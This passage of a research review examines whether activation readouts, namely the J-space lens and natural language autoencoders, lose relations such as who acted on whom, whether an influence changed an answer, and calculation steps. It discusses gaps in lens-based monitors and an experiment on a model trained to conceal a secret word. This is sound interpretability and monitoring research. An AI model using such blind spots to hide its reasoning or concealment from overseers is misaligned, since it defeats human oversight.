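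J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

W is the model's last matrix, which turns a state into a score for each token, and norm is the rescaling that comes before it. Averaging removes effects specific to one context. A high score for "court" therefore means that an activation like this one generally makes the model more likely to write "court", now or later.

The method gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction, but only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues call the part of an activation that a small number of them can build up, with positive weights, its J-space component. It never accounts for more than 10% of an activation's variance. (The figure of 6–7% that Dawlah and colleagues quote for activations is the original paper's figure for vectors that represent single concepts.)

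The paper's main claim is that this small component works like the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a shared store that many processes can read and whose contents a person can report. In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model named it, and swapping the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". The researchers then split concept vectors into a J-space part and a remainder, and ran similar swaps with each. Swapping the J-space part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder, which held about 93% of the variance.

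According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, Claude still spoke fluently, recalled simple facts and used correct grammar when researchers blocked its J-space. Grammar is a large part of how a sentence conveys who did what to whom, so a model might well keep track of these roles outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues leave this open, noting that a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that the three concepts are present but not how the model connects them.

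### Who treated whom

Dawlah and colleagues studied that question in three open models: Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3-27B. Their sentences come in sets of four, like the ones about Ana and Ben. In each set, a target person, such as a doctor, either performs or undergoes the action and is mentioned either first or second. The sentences cover three pairs of people and four types of construction, for a total of 2,400 per model.

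They took activations about three quarters of the way through each model and trained linear probes to tell whether the target was performing the action. One probe read the full activation and another read only its J-space component, built from 16 word directions. A third read what remained after subtracting that component. The last read a projection onto 16 random directions, to check whether any equally small part of the activation would do as well. At the end of the sentence, the accuracies were:

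| Probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything except the J-space component | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| 16 random directions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space component | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Removing the J-space component hardly affects the probe, while keeping only that component leaves it little better than guessing. By the retention formula, the J-space keeps 0.15–0.18 of the full probe's advantage over chance, compared with 0.19–0.29 for the random directions. The J-space did not outperform the random directions with quadratic probes or other settings either. Dawlah and colleagues conclude that a monitor built on the lens would miss role assignments that the model represents.

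This is good evidence that the lens loses roles, but not that it loses them selectively. To show that, the researchers would also have needed to probe the same J-space components for content, such as which people or which action the sentence mentions.

An appendix shows that the near-perfect scores on full activations come from pairs of people that the probe had already seen, although the paper's methods section describes testing on pairs left out of training. On unseen pairs, the probe was right only 28% of the time at the end of the sentence, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The experiment therefore doesn't support the variance calculation's assumption that one direction r records the roles for all names.

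The label "the target is performing the action" may partly explain why the probe failed. The target is a doctor in one pair and a driver in another, so a single probe has to find one direction for "the order is right", and it can fail to do so even when an activation holds the roles perfectly. This doesn't explain why the score was so far below 50%. Dawlah and colleagues attribute that to the probing setup, because it happened both with the J-space and with everything outside it.

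At the target's own name, probes on the full activation were right 59–64% of the time for unseen pairs, and probes on the J-space 51–52%. The first range should be compared with a maximum of about 75%, because a probe can only guess when the target comes first in an active or passive sentence. The model hasn't reached the verb at that point, so the activation at "doctor" is the same in "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer". The scores are also noisy, since 16 random directions did better than the full activation in Qwen (71% compared with 59%).

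The models also read each sentence before the question about it, which is another reason for caution. Gurnee and colleagues found that the timing of a question can affect what enters the J-space. When they told a model beforehand that it would have to name the tense of a passage, "past" appeared in the lens as the model read. When they asked it only to continue the passage, "past" did not appear, even though the model continued in the past tense. Asking "who treated someone?" before the sentence might therefore bring roles into the J-space that were absent in Dawlah and colleagues' test.

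### Changing the J-space

Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the model's record of roles. In one of their examples, the model completes "Who treated someone? The" after each of four sentences about a doctor and a lawyer. They measure its preference for "doctor" over "lawyer" in log-odds, where positive numbers favour the doctor:

| | Doctor mentioned first | Doctor mentioned second |
|---|---|---|
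| Doctor treats lawyer | +8.75 | +8.37 |
| Lawyer treats doctor | −1.00 | −2.38 |

The top row averages 8.56 and the bottom row −1.69, so the gap between the roles is 10.25. Adding a vector that only makes the word "doctor" more likely would raise all four numbers and leave the gap unchanged. To show that they had changed the roles, the researchers needed a vector that shrank the gap both when added and when subtracted.

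The direction they fitted shifted the answers of both Gemma models, but its effect on the gap was no larger than that of a direction fitted for someone who wasn't in the sentence. This result is weak because a check of the method failed. Exchanging the J-space directions for two people, such as a doctor and a nurse, barely changed any model's answers, so the interventions may have been too small to affect roles.

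Removing the ten strongest J-space word directions at the target's name cut Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on the role question from 99% to 74%, while removing ten random directions had almost no effect. Without the word directions, the model could still tell which participant matched a professional description 92% of the time, so it hadn't simply lost track of who was who. Qwen showed no such drop. Gemma-3-12B did worse on both tasks, which makes its result hard to interpret. Only Gemma-3-27B, then, clearly depends on the J-space to work out the roles, even though a probe can hardly read them there. Dawlah and colleagues can't say whether this is due to the model's size or its instruction tuning.

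### From a word list to free text

These results only partly apply to free-text verbalisers. A verbaliser receives the full activation, from which a probe can recover the roles of familiar pairs almost perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues expect free-text methods to express relationships that the lens can't, but with a greater risk of confabulation.

The swap experiments give an indirect reason to expect verbalisers to lose roles, though. Content outside the J-space had little effect on what the model reported, and a verbaliser usually starts as a copy of the model. If the same is true when a copy receives an activation in place of a word, an untrained method such as patching might report the concepts and leave out their roles. Training on reconstruction could overcome this. The three models in Dawlah and colleagues' test also answered the role question correctly 79–99% of the time, so a model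 can report roles when asked about them.

Dawlah and colleagues suggest repeating their test with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Gemma-3-27B. Anthropic has released one for this model, and the test sentences and code are public. The NLA reads layer 41 and the published probes read layer 46, so the tester would have to train new probes for layer 41. It would also be wise to replace verbs like "treated". The mean of the four log-odds above is +3.4, which suggests that the model favours the doctor whatever the sentence, and a verbaliser might default to the doctor too.

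A test could also use the pair that motivates the paper, a model that deceives its user and a user who deceives the model. Denamganaï mentions StateWitness, a verbaliser that scores questions about deception by comparing two forced choices. Giving it these two statements would directly test whether it distinguishes who deceives whom, although it would show which statement StateWitness favours rather than what it would write unprompted.

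### Whether an influence changed the answer

Just as an explanation can lose who did what to whom, it can lose cause and effect by mentioning an influence and an answer without saying that one led to the other. In the self-published, single-author study *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood tested this on the two smallest NLAs that Anthropic released, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model.

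Sood put each question to the model twice, with and without an added influence. The influence was a person's stated opinion, a claim that most people choose a certain option, or a run of examples that all had the same answer letter. A trial counted as swayed if the model's answer changed to the option the influence favoured. The NLA then explained the activation at the last token of the influenced prompt. Sood tested whether a classifier could recover three facts from the explanation: which option the influence favoured, which option the model chose, and whether the influence had changed the choice.

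Sood reports the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen swayed trial than to a randomly chosen unswayed one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Accuracy would be misleading because, on survey questions, the influences swayed the models in only 6–23% of trials, so a classifier that always answered "not swayed" would be right at least 77% of the time.

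On those survey questions, the explanations revealed the model's answer with an AUROC of at least 0.98 and the direction of the influence with at least 0.81. They did much worse on whether the influence had changed the answer:

| Influence | Probe on the activation | Explanation | Model's answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a stated opinion | 0.683 | 0.601 | 0.616 |
| Claim about what most people choose | 0.859 | 0.577 | 0.579 |

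The explanation was no more useful than the answer itself, which anyone can read without an NLA. For the claim about most people, a probe using only one dimension of the activation reached 0.765. Across the datasets, Sood reports that the probe beat the text by 0.06 to 0.28. On another dataset, where users state an opinion before asking about it, the explanations scored 0.83–0.92. However, that dataset has only 32 distinct claims, and Sood suspects that similar wording made it easier.

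These figures fit the hypothesis, but neither side of the comparison measures quite what a test of relations needs. The text classifier counts words and pairs of adjacent words, so it could use a phrase like "was persuaded" but would miss a causal link that depends on the structure of a longer sentence. An ordinary reader might find more in the same explanations.

The probe's success is ambiguous too. Whether an influence *changed* an answer depends on what the model would have answered without it, but the activation comes from a run that included the influence. The probe may be detecting something that only predicts a change, such as a weak preference of the model's own or a match between the suggested option and the coming answer. Predicting from the question text alone scored 0.614 in one run. Bazzani and Mossing suspected that activations in their model held little information about whether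 a hint had swayed it, but Sood's score of 0.859 is evidence that some activations hold at least a useful clue.

### A true statement that didn't help

Sood also tested why the explanations omit the link, with a version of the fourth check for finding where a relation is lost. Sood took 200 explanations and added to each a sentence stating that the user's opinion had influenced the model, a sentence denying it, or an unrelated sentence of similar length. The reconstructor turned every version back into an activation. The true sentence helped no more than the false one, and both made the reconstruction worse than the unrelated sentence did.

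Sood infers that training never rewarded the verbaliser for reporting the link, so no change of prompt could bring it out. This is plausible, but the test has two weaknesses. It measures the error of the whole vector, which is insensitive to a single claim. Sood also ran it only on the dataset with 32 claims, where the explanations already revealed a change fairly well, so an added sentence could help less.

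Sood tested whether a language model could judge which of two explanations had been swayed. The judge did well when a sentence in the swayed explanation named the influence. But when Sood planted an unusual word in every swayed explanation and no others, the judge picked the right one only 43% of the time for Qwen and 70.5% for Gemma, so Sood stopped using it.

That may be too harsh. Unless the judge was given the planted word's meaning or labelled examples, it had no basis for treating the word as a sign of influence. Planted statements of who sued whom are a more relevant check for a test of roles.

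Bersia and Gaintseva found that a probe could read single words that an activation oracle failed to name, so even a clear gap between a probe and a text would not show that relations are especially likely to be lost. Sood doesn't report how well a probe recovers the answer or the direction of the influence, so we can't compare the loss of the causal link with the loss of content.

### Naming the answer to an analogy

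The most encouraging result for verbalisers comes from *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. It revives a well-known experiment with word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The researchers did this arithmetic with activations and had an NLA explain the result:

h = h(king) − h(man) + h(woman)

They built 30,176 such combinations from 905 words and tested all four NLAs that Anthropic released. When the activations came from the words themselves, the fourth word appeared in 80–87% of explanations. The two added words appeared in 27–34% and 45–78% of those explanations, and the subtracted word almost never appeared. At some later tokens, none of the four words appeared in the explanations.

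The activation for "woman" alone might be enough to produce "queen", so the researchers also explained that activation by itself. In analogies where the single word's activation never produced the target, the combined vector still did so in 77–82% of explanations. The verbaliser was evidently responding to the combined vector and not just to one of its parts.

Does naming the right word amount to stating a relation? The arithmetic gives a reason to doubt it. Take "Paris is to France as Rome is to Italy", which becomes

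h(France) − h(Paris) + h(Rome)

Now take "Paris is to Rome as France is to Italy", which links capitals to capitals and countries to countries. It becomes

h(Rome) − h(Paris) + h(France)

The two vectors are identical because the order of addition makes no difference. "Italy" is the right answer to both analogies, but no explanation of the vector could state which relation the researchers meant. The researchers applied the relation themselves by adding and subtracting vectors, so the verbaliser only had to name the word that the result resembled. The experiment also had no probe. A simple probe would check how often the combined vector lies closer to the activation of "Italy" than to those of the other words.

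The kind of association that Rohweder and colleagues describe could lead an explanation of the activation at "France" to mention Paris without stating that it is France's capital.

The plus and minus signs are better evidence. "Man" and "king" are closely related, yet the explanations often mentioned the added word and hardly ever the subtracted one. A verbaliser that listed every concept involved would have mentioned both. But the explanations conveyed the minus sign by leaving a word out, and a list of words could do the same.

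### Subtracting one lawsuit from the other

The same method could test roles directly. If h_A is the activation after "Ana sued Ben." and h_B the one after "Ben sued Ana.", the difference h_A − h_B cancels what the two sentences share. In the simple model where the relation has 2% of the variance, it would make up nearly all of the difference. If an NLA that flattens the relation in h_A described it correctly from the difference, the relation's small share of the variance would be a likely cause of the loss. A failure would be harder to interpret because NLAs aren't trained on differences. Qin and colleagues calculated such vectors for swapping two people's places, but did not have a verbaliser describe them.

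*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* also subtracted the activations of an original model from those of a version trained to conceal a secret word. A full description of the difference would name the word and state that the model was hiding it. For three of the four models, explanations tended not to name the word at the same tokens where they mentioned hints or secrets. The paper suggests that this is because explanations are short and one concept crowds out the other. The result is closer to dropout than to flattening, since one of the two parts is missing.

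They then trained two of the NLAs further, with an extra reward for naming the target word. For secret words not used in this training, the Qwen NLA named the word in 35.8% of explanations, up from 9.2%. Its mentions of concealment fell by an average of 9 percentage points, while the Gemma NLA's rose by about as much. Rewarding a verbaliser for naming a content word can therefore make it describe less of what the model does with that word, but this happened in only one of the two NLAs.

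### The steps of a calculation

A calculation also consists of parts and relations, so an explanation might list the right numbers without showing which ones the model added or multiplied. A test posted on a research forum used the NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B to check for this. The models had to answer about 900 easy competition problems immediately, so they had to do any working in a single forward pass. The NLAs then explained the activation at the last token before the answer.

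Several copies of Claude Opus 4.7 graded the explanations separately for the answer, the intermediate values, the method, and whether the reasoning led coherently to the answer. Gemma and Llama each solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. For those solved problems, the explanations did as follows:

| | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the answer | 84% | 78% |
| Makes clear which number is the answer | 42% | 44% |
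| At least hints at a way to reach it | 76% | 60% |
| Resembles a connected chain of reasoning | 16% | 16% |

In one problem, 12 boys and 3 scout leaders each need 3 bottles of water. Gemma's explanation included the intermediate value 15 but did not show that it was 12 + 3. For an equation with four solutions, another explanation listed all four but gave no method. Both explanations seem to lose the relations, since they give the numbers without the steps that connect them. The opposite happened for the number of diagonals in an octagon, where the explanation gave the general formula and the answer but no intermediate value.

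The missing steps may never have been in the activations. A small linear probe for the first token of Gemma's answer did no better at the layer the NLA reads than always guessing "1", which was right 35% of the time. At the last layer, the probe reached about 80% accuracy. It had little training data, so it may have missed something, but without a successful probe we can't count an omission from the explanation as a loss. The experiment didn't include probes for the intermediate values or the operations.

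The steps that did appear may have been invented. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote explanations from the problem text alone, the reconstructor did as well with the best of ten attempts as with the NLA's own explanation. An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B gave clearer solutions than the NLAs. But with access to the activations for the problem text, it wrote convincing solutions just as often when the model's answer was badly wrong. The oracle seems to have recovered the problem and solved it itself.

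Small changes to a problem were also hard to see in the reconstructions. When only the price of a can of soup changed, the average activation across all versions was closer to the real activation than any NLA's reconstruction was. Gemma's NLA still responded to the price, while Qwen's apparently did not. This is another reason to test roles along their own direction instead of by total error.

### The tests compared

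The table includes Denamganaï's test of altered claims and Li and colleagues' test of invented facts. The last column uses the distinction from the coding scheme for "Ana sued Ben".

| Test | Kind of relation | Readout | Probe on the same activations | Flattening separated from dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawlah and colleagues | Who did what to whom | J-space component, no free text | Yes, near-perfect on familiar pairs | Doesn't apply |
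| Sood | Whether an influence changed an answer | NLA explanation | Yes, 0.68 and 0.86 AUROC on survey questions | No |
| *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* | Analogies between words | NLA explanation | No | No, scored by matching words |
| Single-pass arithmetic | Steps of a calculation | NLA explanation, activation oracle | Only for the first token of the answer, without success | Partly, with separate grades for values and method |
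| Denamganaï | Claims of any kind | Reconstruction from edited explanations | No | No |
| Li and colleagues | Which attribute belongs to which person | Answers to questions | Yes, but only 25% accurate | No |
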